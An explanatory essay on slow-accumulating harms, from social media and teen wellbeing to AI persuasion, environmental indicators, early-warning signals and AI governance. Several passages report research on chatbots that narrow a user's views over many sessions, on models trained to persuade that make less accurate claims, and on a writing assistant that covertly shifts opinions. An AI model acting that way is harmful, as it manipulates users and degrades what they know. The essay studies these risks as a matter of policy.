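An average can hide people who are badly affected. If social media lowered the wellbeing of one teenager in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and raised everyone else's by 0.05, the average change would be −0.005, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Effects do differ between teenagers. When Ine Beyens and colleagues followed 63 Dutch adolescents for a week, 46 per cent felt better after browsing social media, 10 per cent felt worse and the rest felt no different. But searching for the harmed group can produce false positives. A researcher who runs independent tests on 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there.

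Teenagers may also turn to social media because they are unhappy. Orben and colleagues followed more than 17,000 young people in Britain and found evidence of influence in both directions. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, and lower satisfaction predicted heavier use afterwards. Both Haidt and the sceptics can therefore cite the study.

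The hardest problem for experiments is that nearly everyone uses social media. If a girl quits for a study, her friends still use it, and she may miss their jokes and invitations. The experiment measures what she gains by leaving minus what she loses by being left out, so it can't show what would happen if her whole class left.

In a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. Many were apparently using a product they would have preferred not to exist. Braghieri and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on a whole group, since Facebook reached entire colleges, but the Facebook of 2005 had no endless video feed. Australia might eventually provide a better test.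 A smaller share of children there now think that those without social media are missing out, which is the kind of change Haidt would hope for, but their wellbeing has not yet measurably improved as a result.

Official reviews have reached different but compatible conclusions, partly because they set the burden of proof differently. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. That December the National Academies of Sciences found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changed adolescents' health across the population.

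### Accumulative AI risk

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper published in October, argues that AI safety researchers should learn from this history. It uses "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. Its main example is much smaller in scale than Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which is about society's systems failing together. In the example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is kind, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, and the alternatives become harder to consider.

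A social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection, infer what she fears, remember it the next week and bring it into a conversation about something else. Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize, without new data, that these abilities link observing a user to influencing her more tightly than a feed does.

They use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They name three obstacles to seeing such harms: visibility, attribution and measurement. A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a slow loss of confidence leaves no such record. Attribution is hard because loneliness may be the reason a person uses a chatbot rather than a result of using it. To measure harm, researchers have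 to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average may hide harm to some people.

The methodological part of this is sound, because a company that has checked a million answers and found nothing wrong still knows little about how a year of such answers affects someone. It is harder to show that anyone is neglecting these harms. "Underestimation" implies that the harm is larger than people think, which nobody can know before measuring it, and Li, Jiang and Liu do not measure how much attention slow harms get. Social media is an awkward example for them, since its slow harms have led to national legislation and billions of dollars in settlements. Courts have started to apply the same reasoning to AI more quickly. UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health* reports that OpenAI already faces several lawsuits over ChatGPT's design.

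### What AI is doing to public knowledge

Epistemic degradation faces all three obstacles, but researchers have good evidence on some of its parts, and the firmest is on persuasion. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

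These participants were paid to discuss politics with a machine, which few people choose to do in their free time. Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that people who believed a conspiracy theory believed it about 20 per cent less after a conversation with a chatbot, and the effect lasted at least two months.

The amount of AI-written text is easier to establish than its influence. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran 186,000 articles from American newspapers through a detection program in 2025 and estimated that AI had written all or part of 9 per cent of them. Only five of the 100 flagged articles they checked disclosed the use of AI. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of new English-language web articles were AI-generated by late 2024, but that people had written 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in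 Google's results. Detectors make mistakes, and counting AI-written articles doesn't show how many people read them or were misled by them.

Evidence that AI makes people think alike is thinner. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans, which concerns style more than opinion. In an earlier experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that quietly favoured one answer, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. If millions of people used one assistant with the same slant, such small shifts could narrow the range of public opinion, but no study has yet shown this happening across a whole country.

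The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories found that only 7 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, and 15 per cent of those under 25. That year the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists check about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, often with sourcing. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the error rate may be different now.

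Earlier fears about misinformation are a reason for caution. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of what Americans read and watched each day. Ceren Budak and colleagues concluded in *Nature* in 2024 that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low on average and concentrated among a small group who already wanted it. In 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence on AI and elections and found that predictions of serious disruption had mostly not come true. Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that people who worry about misinformation tend to think others are more gullible than themselves, which may help explain why misinformation ranks so high as a concern in polls.

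But these researchers mostly counted false stories and the people who saw them. Epistemic degradation also includes distrust of things that are true. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians benefit from calling a real scandal fake. The tactic worked when the scandal was reported in writing and mostly failed when there was video. The data were collected between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could generate convincing video from a text prompt, so video may now be less effective against the tactic.

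Even a perfect experiment might leave people disagreeing about whether public knowledge had got worse. People whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook in 2018 became less polarised on political issues but also knew less about the news. Whether Facebook had been good for their understanding depends on which of these effects matters more. Chatbots could also have mixed effects, correcting one person's conspiracy theory while giving another person a well-written argument for theirs.

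### Slow recognition or early alarm

Warnings about social media came earlier, and from more people, than the argument about creeping risks would predict. Researchers were publishing them within a decade of Facebook's launch, and governments imposed age limits while the average effect was still in dispute. The broad claim that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression has raised alarm without yet being proven, and it may turn out to be mistaken. It is fairer to say that narrower harms were recognized too slowly. Instagram could have removed graphic images of self-harm before Molly Russell's father went on television, and the reason to do so was clear without a large study of adolescents.

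Waiting for proof of harm would not necessarily have been wiser, because social media's spread made that proof harder to get. By the time researchers wanted to compare adolescents who used social media with those who didn't, few adolescents were not using it. In 2025 most people still did not get news from chatbots, so researchers could follow people as they started and compare them with people who had not. That comparison will get harder as chatbots become more common.

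## Single indicators that make slow trends visible

Researchers who start measuring a slow harm late have no earlier measurements to compare it with. The chemist Charles David Keeling avoided this problem with carbon dioxide by starting in March 1958, when he began measuring its concentration in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Other scientists have continued the series since his death. The concentration was about 315 parts per million when he started, and by 2025 the yearly average had passed 425. The graph of these readings, the Keeling curve, shows the combined effect of emissions from millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes in one line. Its starting point stays fixed even if people's idea of normal changes, and journalists and governments can quote a single number from it.

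The trend was hard to see from one month to the next. Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide in spring and summer, so the reading falls by about 6 parts per million between May and early autumn and then climbs again. In the early 1960s the underlying rise was less than 1 part per million a year. Because the seasonal swing is regular, Keeling could compare each May with the one before, and a few years of readings revealed the rise.

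Global mean temperature takes more work to measure, because scientists have to combine readings from thousands of weather stations, ships and buoys. They average how far each place departs from its own normal, and usually compare the result with 1850–1900. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above that baseline. Temperature is more directly linked to harm than carbon dioxide is, but it fluctuates more from year to year. After the very hot year of 1998, people who doubted climate change could claim for more than a decade that warming had stopped, while the Keeling curve kept rising every year.

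Neither series has brought emissions under control. The world now emits more than four times as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as it did in 1958. Governments might have done even less without the two graphs, but nobody can test that.

### Temperatures and frozen lakes

The form of an indicator can affect how serious a trend looks. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half saw the average temperature of each winter, and half saw only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that both versions showed an equally strong trend.

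The researchers recruited 799 people and analysed answers from 766. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants who saw the freezing record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the temperature group had seen temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the main effect as 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. An average rating from the freezing group would therefore be higher than about 66 per cent of ratings from the temperature group.

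A further experiment with 398 people suggests why. About 73 per cent of those who saw the freezing record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures, and people who perceived a shift rated the effect of climate change higher. Neither kind of graph contained a shift, because the researchers had built both with a steady trend. A statistical model for detecting sudden changes produced a similar error. It could treat a slow rise in temperature as ordinary variation between winters, but it was more likely to identify a particular year as the break when given only a series of frozen winters that gradually gave way to unfrozen ones.

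The result also held for real lakes. Among 235 people who saw records from one of five lakes, the freezing group rated the effect at 7.76 and the temperature group at 6.71. But Liu and colleagues chose the five lakes whose freezing records had the strongest trends, so the gap might be smaller for a typical lake. Participants spent about two minutes on the task and saw 80 years of data at once, which is very different from living through those years. The experiments measured how serious people thought the change was, but not whether they wanted to act on it.

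It is hard to say whether the higher ratings were more accurate, since there is no correct answer to how much a town "has been affected by climate change". But the freezing record did leave more people with a false belief about how the change had happened. A yes-or-no record can also hide a trend completely. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 29°F, and that temperature varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 3°F.

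| Long-run winter average | Share of winters in which the lake freezes |
|---|---|
| 20°F | 99.9% |
| 23°F | 98% |
| 26°F | 84% |
| 29°F | 50% |
| 32°F | 16% |

The first 3 degrees of warming would leave the town with about two fewer frozen winters per century, and nobody would notice. A later 3 degrees would leave it with 34 fewer. A yes-or-no indicator is most useful when conditions are already near the threshold between yes and no.

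### What the Living Planet Index averages

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so measurements from one remote observatory can represent much of the world. Indicators that track something more varied depend much more on how the analyst combines the measurements. The best-known example is the *Living Planet Index*, which the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) produces for the conservation charity WWF. Its 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species and reports an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022.

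The 73 per cent figure in the 2024 Living Planet Index is an average decline across the animal populations it tracks. Many people take it to mean that the world has lost 73 per cent of its wild animals, but Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) explains that it doesn't mean this, or that 73 per cent of species are declining or extinct. In the 2024 data, 50 per cent of populations were falling, 43 per cent were growing and 7 per cent were stable.

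To calculate the index for each year, its makers divide the size of each population by its size the year before and take the geometric mean of these ratios, first within species and then across groups of animals and regions. They then multiply the previous year's index by that mean. In an example from Science Norway, a black rhino population in Tanzania fell from about 3,800 animals to 160 between 1980 and 2017, while one in Botswana grew from 30 to 50.

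| Way of combining the two populations | Decline |
|---|---|
| Average of the two percentage changes | 15% |
| Geometric mean, as in the index | 74% |
| Total number of rhinos | 95% |

Science Norway gives the index's result as a 15 per cent decline, but that is the ordinary average of a 96 per cent fall and a 67 per cent rise. The geometric mean is √((160 ÷ 3,800) × (50 ÷ 30)), or about 0.26, which is a 74 per cent decline. All three figures are correct, and they describe the same net loss of 3,620 rhinos.

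A geometric mean is also very sensitive to extremes. If nine populations stay the same size and a tenth falls by 99 per cent, the average decline is 37 per cent. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) removed the 354 populations that had declined most, 2.4 per cent of the 14,700 then in the index, and the average changed from a fall of more than half to slight growth. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations deepened the average decline to 71 per cent. Their own analysis, which separated out the extreme populations, found no overall trend among the remaining 98.6 per cent, though it did find widespread declines in parts of the Indo-Pacific.

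The treatment of zero counts also affects the index. If researchers count no animals in a year, the ratio to the next year cannot be calculated, so the index's makers add 1 per cent of the population's average size to every count in that series. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, left the zeros out instead, and the overall decline shrank from 67 to 48 per cent. They also found that four counts of one viper population in the 1970s had lowered the whole index for Europe and northern Asia, because no other reptile or amphibian there had data for those years.

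McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who produce the index, answer some of the criticism well in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. They have excluded the vipers since 2020. Starting the index in 1980, 1990 or 2000 gives much the same decline of about 2.5 to 2.8 per cent a year, so sparse data from the 1970s can't be the main cause. They keep the zeros because some are real local extinctions. If they also dropped populations with few counts, as their critics did, they would lose 79 per cent of the land populations in Central and South America, where the index reports some of the steepest falls.

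Both sides accept that nobody has a true figure to check the index against. Toszogyova and colleagues add that the real decline could even be worse, because many populations disappeared before anyone had counted them. The evidence is reasonably clear that some monitored populations have collapsed, but much less clear about what has happened to a typical one. A single headline number can't show this difference, but critics could find it because most of the data and code are public.

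Changes to an indicator's underlying data can also look like a worsening trend. The reported decline grew from 69 per cent in the 2022 edition to 73 per cent in 2024, but Our World in Data found that hardly any of the difference came from the two extra years. The makers had added populations and removed non-native species, which shifted the entire trend line.

### Five tests for an indicator

These cases suggest five tests.

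1. The indicator tracks harm, or something with a known link to harm, and not just activity.
2. It has a baseline from before the change or early in it.
3. The people who produce it have no stake in the result.
4. It is hard to game.
5. It would show improvement if things got better.

The Keeling curve measures a cause of harm, but it passes the first test because physicists understand well enough how carbon dioxide warms the planet. It is also almost impossible to game, but it is slow to show improvement. Global emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 because of Covid-19, yet the curve barely changed, since the concentration of carbon dioxide keeps rising as long as people emit more than oceans and plants absorb.

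The Living Planet Index has a similar weakness. If every population in it grew by 10 per cent, the index would rise from 27 to about 30 per cent of its 1970 level, and the headline figure would still be a decline of about 70 per cent. Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that the recovery of tigers, green turtles and bluefin tuna has not been enough to change the global figure. Publishing the latest yearly change beside the total would help.

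People are more likely to game a number once it becomes a target. After the British government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, a noticeably large share of patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline. Some of them were probably treated sooner than they would have been, but the figures overstated the improvement in care.

### Candidates for AI

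The table applies the tests to seven possible indicators. The judgements are rough, and several depend on who collects the data.

| Indicator | Latest value | Tracks harm | Baseline | Independent | Hard to game | Shows improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours (2026) | No, capability | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's R&D automation index | 26% (August 2026) | No, use | Short | No | No | No |
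| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | Yes, if AI is the cause | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Labour's share of income, US business | About 54% (late 2025) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Share of new text written by AI | About half of new web articles (late 2024) | No, activity | Partly | Varies | No | No |
| Unaided competence | No general series; adult literacy averages 260 out of 500 in OECD countries (2022–23) | Partly | For basic skills | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
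| Share of important decisions that people can review or reverse | None | Yes | No | Depends on who counts | No | Yes, if the reviews are real |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this time horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. By May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The time horizon is a good way to see that AI is improving quickly, but nobody knows how an extra hour translates into lost jobs or worse decisions. The time horizon rose more than fourfold between those two models,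 while the employment gap for young workers grew by only about a quarter over roughly the same period.

Anthropic's index measures how much the company uses Claude in its own AI research and development. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A high figure is also good advertising for Claude, and the company might want one to support its warnings about the pace of AI. A fall in the index could mean that people had regained control of the research, or only that Claude had become worse at it.

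The employment gap comes closest to passing all five tests, but it can show a harm without showing that AI caused it, since the payroll researchers could not rule out other explanations. Labour's share of income matters because, in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence as their work stops earning most of the income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has figures back to 1947, an excellent baseline, but changes in the share are also hard to attribute to AI. It fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before language models. It also often rises in recessions because profits fall faster than wages, so a rise is not always good news for workers.

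Counts of AI-written text are a poor measure of epistemic degradation. They include accurate weather reports as well as invented quotations, and writers can edit their text to evade detection programs. A better measure would be how well people distinguish real recordings from fake ones. Every year, researchers would show a random sample of adults a mixture of both, and record how often people believed the fakes and how often they rejected the real ones. They would need both rates because people who believed nothing would reject every fake. Researchers would also have to update the fakes as the technology improved, which would make it hard to tell whether people's judgement had got worse or the fakes had got better. The error rate would still be worth knowing, because both affect how often people make these mistakes in real life.

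The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading, arithmetic and problem-solving, provides a partial baseline for unaided competence. Its latest round took place in 2022 and 2023, before most people had used a chatbot much. Literacy had already stagnated or fallen in most participating countries over the previous decade, so AI would not necessarily be the cause of a further fall. The survey also covers only basic skills. Studies such as the one of Polish colonoscopy centres have examined deskilling among professionals, but few professions regularly test people without their software.

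No usable data series tracks loss of agency. Governments could count how many decisions about benefits, loans or parole people can appeal to a human, but an institution could satisfy that measure by assigning 10,000 files a year to one official with the power to overrule the software. The share of decisions that officials reverse would also be unreliable, because a fall from 8 to 2 per cent could mean either that the software had improved or that the officials had stopped reading the files.

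An outside auditor could tell these apart by adding made-up cases with known mistakes to an agency's files and recording how many the reviewers corrected. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. With 200 planted errors a year, a fall in the share corrected from 80 to 70 per cent would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real decline. With 50 a year, the same fall would be only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. Auditors would need to start soon, while some agencies still decide most cases without AI and can provide a baseline.

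## Governing a slow risk before it becomes a crisis

An indicator makes no difference unless somebody has to act on it. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) describe three occasions when organisations usually revise their list of risks: after an accident or near miss, after a visible change in their surroundings such as a new regulation or competitor, and during a planned review of possible futures. A creeping risk rarely causes an accident that anyone connects with it, and each change may be too small to prompt a revision. Early action therefore depends mostly on planned reviews, which are easy to postpone.

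### Two workshops and a framework

IRGC took up slow-developing catastrophic risks in August 2011, when a small group of scientists and policymakers met in Venice for three days. According to IRGC's *Workshop on Slow-Developing Catastrophic Risks*, they used "catastrophe" for any tipping point or regime shift, good or bad, so the term covered both the fall of a dictatorship and the collapse of a fishery. The physicist Len Fisher then wrote a concept note, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes* (2013), the starting point for a second workshop in Zurich that June. IRGC's *Expert Workshop on the Governance of Slow-Developing Catastrophic Risks* lists the questions discussed there, including how to base policy on evidence when scientists have no firm conclusion. Nursimulu (2015) reviewed the results of both workshops in *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks*. She thinks policymakers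 struggle with these risks because they are not imminent and nobody knows what a transition would bring.

Fisher's note ends by outlining a framework for governments. The table applies the framework's steps to an imaginary benefits office that lets AI draft its decisions.

| Step | What officials do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Identify the main forces for change and the futures they could lead to | Imagine staff who still check every draft, and staff who no longer can |
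| Characterisation | Establish the type of risk, its timescale, who would gain or lose, and where the system's boundaries are | Decide whether to include the courts and charities that deal with appeals |
| Assessment | Model how the risk could develop, and look for thresholds and warning signs | Measure how many planted errors staff catch each year |
| Judgement | Weigh the trade-offs and decide whether to intervene, and at what stage | Compare faster payments with more uncorrected mistakes |
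| Management options | Work out possible measures, with science as a basis for regulation | Consider keeping some cases free of AI |

IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) extend the process by having organisations test and carry out their strategy, monitor the results and return to earlier steps when they learn something new. A "navigator" coordinates the work. The guidelines take the term from ships and aircraft, and note that the navigator is not the captain. This is also a weakness, because the person watching for slow risks may have no power to change the strategy.

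Officials who follow the steps may still decide not to act. The 2015 guidelines list doing nothing as one of six management options, which is reasonable because many emerging risks fade. But a deliberate decision to wait looks like neglect unless officials record their reasons and say when they will review the risk.

### Why IRGC prefers resilience to prediction

IRGC concluded that resilient social and economic structures, which can adapt quickly to sudden change, are the best and often the only way to cope with slow-developing catastrophic risks. Economies and ecosystems contain many feedback loops, so a small change in one part can have large effects elsewhere. The 2015 guidelines illustrate how quickly forecasts become unreliable. If a forecast depends on five successive developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of going the expected way, it has only a 33 per cent chance of being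 right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A government that prepared only for the most likely future would be unprepared about two times in three.

Trial and error doesn't work well either. The 2018 guidelines explain that people near a tipping point keep repeating a mistake because they see good results until they cross it, and by then it may be too expensive to act on what they have learned.

The same guidelines describe collapses in complex systems as often foreseeable but largely inevitable. This is hard to reconcile with their advice that fisheries managers avoid crossing tipping points. The claim makes more sense if it means that some collapses will always happen, not that any particular fishery is bound to collapse.

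Resilience has drawbacks. Spare capacity looks wasteful until someone needs it. If the benefits office keeps one case in twenty free of AI, it pays more for those cases every year and sees no benefit until the software fails. Preparing for failure can also make people more willing to risk it. IRGC's *An Introduction to 2nd volume of the resource guide on resilience* (2018) acknowledges that resilience may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. Calling for "resilience" can also be a polite way of leaving a problem to its victims, as when a government tells every displaced clerk to retrain but does nothing about hiring.

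### Warning signs of a threshold

Some systems behave differently as they approach a threshold, which could give officials time to act. Suppose *x* is the difference between the amount of algae in a lake this week and the usual amount. Each week a fraction *a* of the previous week's difference remains, and the weather adds a random disturbance:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + noise

When *a* is small, the lake recovers quickly from a disturbance. As it approaches the point at which it will turn murky, the processes that pull it back to normal weaken and *a* rises towards 1. Researchers call this critical slowing down. If the noise has a variance of σ² and is independent from week to week, the variance *V* of *x* settles at a level where *V* = *a*²*V* + σ², which gives:

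*V* = σ² ÷ (1 − *a*²)

| *a* | Share of a disturbance left after five weeks | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3 |

The lake fluctuates more in the bottom row than in the top one, even though the weather is no more variable, because the lake hasn't recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives. Successive weeks also become more alike because a system that changes slowly stays close to its recent past, as *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains. In this model, the correlation between one week and the next is *a*. Researchers therefore look for a rise in both variance and this autocorrelation.

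The signals appeared in an experiment on a Wisconsin lake, described in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish until the food web changed, and variance and autocorrelation rose as the change approached. The review also describes sediment from another lake, which shows that the water flickered between clear and murky for years before it turned murky for good.

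### False alarms and misses

Early warning signals have performed much worse outside experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the methods on plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few true critical transitions, and most of the indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested whether temperature could warn of a bee colony's collapse, and its result suggests that beekeepers can't rely on these signals either.

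Systems can tip without slowing down first. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by a gradual approach to a threshold from tipping caused by random shocks or by conditions changing too fast for the system to follow. The theory of critical slowing down applies to the gradual approach. Even then, a warning may come too late, since *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the signals may emerge only very close to the threshold. Researchers may also be measuring the wrong variable. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that a variable gives a warning only if it is closely tied to the part of the system that is losing stability.

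False alarms also have several causes. Variance can rise simply because the disturbances have changed, and Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions. Studying only systems that collapsed makes the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a system pushed into collapse by a chance run of disturbances will often show rising variance just beforehand, because that run is itself a large fluctuation.

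An alarm is even less likely to be correct when few systems are close to a threshold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are close to one, and a test detects 80 per cent of them but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others. The test will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the alarms will be correct.

Social statistics are usually too sparse for the method. When *a* is 0.9, neighbouring observations are so alike that 20 yearly figures contain about as much information about variance as two independent ones. More fundamentally, a harm with no threshold gives no such signal. If wages fall by half a per cent a year because employers need fewer people, they can keep falling for decades while *a* stays at 0.5 and the variance around the trend stays the same. That stability would not be reassuring, because the only warning is the trend itself.

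Fisher now puts more emphasis on surprise than on warning. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) argue in *A safe governance space for humanity* that global systems can change dramatically with little or no notice. This strengthens the case for resilience where there may be a threshold, but it helps little with a steady decline, where someone has to notice the trend and decide how much decline is acceptable.

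### Advice that binds nobody

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard look for a different kind of warning, the precursor event, which is a small incident caused by a larger problem. Their 2021 book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, includes case studies of antimicrobial resistance and of WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals. Officials can use the idea by investigating the larger problem after such an incident. After WannaCry, that meant repairing the infected computers and also asking why so many public bodies ran outdated software. If the benefits office wrongly refuses someone money, an investigator could check how many other drafts the same official approved without reading them.

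This advice is useful, but nobody has to follow it. The 2018 IRGC guidelines state that they neither dictate decisions nor prescribe a best objective, and that users must adapt them to each case. The OECD notes that they recommend detecting weak signals to deal with slow threats early, but also state that such threats can be nearly imperceptible at that stage. An official could therefore follow every step, find nothing clear and change nothing.

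Precautionary principles have the same trouble. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that regulators pay special attention to risks with catastrophic worst cases, even when they can't estimate the probability. Fisher and Sandberg report that he called his own principle "lamentably vague" because it does not specify how much information should trigger it or how regulators should count the costs. They also mention that precaution might, paradoxically, stop the research that would solve the problem.

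IRGC's advice is general partly by design. IRGC writes for fisheries, banks and transport ministries, and a rule precise enough to bind one of them would be useless to the others, so somebody else has to turn the advice into duties. OECD's *Implementing the framework on management of emerging critical risks* looked for accountability, the necessary authority, resources and continuous monitoring to judge whether governments had done this. The same criteria would be useful for assessing AI policy.

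### AI rules that wait for an event

The main rules for advanced AI deal with dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, closely tracked a type of risk only if it met five criteria. One was that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual fall in hiring would probably not qualify, because it is not instantaneous and a government might be able to reverse it. The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category and left it to the company's other rules. The framework is this narrow because it helps decide whether a model is safe to release, and no test before release can measure the effects of ten years of use.

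California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition would not cover the same number of people dying one at a time over ten years.

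The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, it also requires providers of those systems, such as the ones used in hiring, to monitor them throughout their lifetime. This monitoring could reveal a slow change in one system. But if a thousand employers each buy a system that works as intended, and together they stop hiring beginners, no provider has a fault to report.

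Chin suggests a way to plan for gradual loss of control before an incident. He maps each catastrophic risk step by step from the initial hazard to the final harm, so that regulators can look for places to intervene. For the benefits office, the steps might run from drafting to routine approval, then to the loss of staff who can decide cases alone. Regulators could set a rule at any of these steps, but the cheapest option would be to keep experienced staff while the office still has them.

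### Making rules respond to accumulation

A threshold can catch a slow harm if it measures the total change since a fixed date. Suppose officials in the benefits office correct 80 per cent of planted errors in 2026, and the share then falls by 2 percentage points a year. A rule requiring action after a drop of 5 points within one year would never apply, but a rule requiring action once the share was 5 points below its 2026 level would apply in the third year, because its baseline does not shift.

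Labour monitoring is the most advanced. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report every quarter the jobs they cut and the posts they left unfilled because of AI. The unfilled posts matter because the payroll evidence shows fewer hires rather than more dismissals.

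Reports like these depend on employers' honesty and self-knowledge. In March 2025 New York State began asking companies that gave notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. According to press reports, none said yes in the first months. Either automation caused none of those layoffs, or companies were reluctant to say so. A bill that relies on companies to identify the cause would have the same problem. Governments would learn more by collecting every large firm's records of hiring and AI use and letting researchers determine the cause.

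A separate California law on companion chatbots comes closest to routine monitoring of chatbot dependence. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts can reveal a rise in distress, but not whether the chatbot contributed to it, and they don't cover people who slowly lose confidence in their own decisions.

Long-term experiments would be better evidence, and large companies could afford them. A developer could randomly give some consenting users a version of its chatbot without memory or without offers to continue the conversation, and survey all participants for two years. Roughly 6,300 people in each group would need to complete the study to give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, about the size found in experiments on leaving Facebook. That is a tiny share of a popular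 chatbot's users. Because the company would have an interest in the result, outside researchers would have to register in advance which outcomes they would measure and publish whatever they found.

Review dates can make governments re-examine their rules even when nothing has happened. The AI Act requires the European Commission to evaluate the law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must also consider each year whether the law's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. If it recommends no changes, the existing rules continue.

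Permission that expires is a stronger safeguard than permission that continues by default, because somebody has to make a case for renewing it. The European Union normally approves the active substance in a new pesticide for no more than ten years, after which the manufacturer must apply for renewal. Regulators often finish their reviews late and extend the old approval in the meantime, so the deadline is less strict than it sounds. A government could still apply the same principle to its own software. It could let an agency automate a type of decision for four years, then renew the permission only if there is evidence that staff can still overrule the software. This would be a poor rule for private uses such as writing letters, where the expense of renewals would usually far outweigh the harm they might prevent.

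### Who is responsible for each harm

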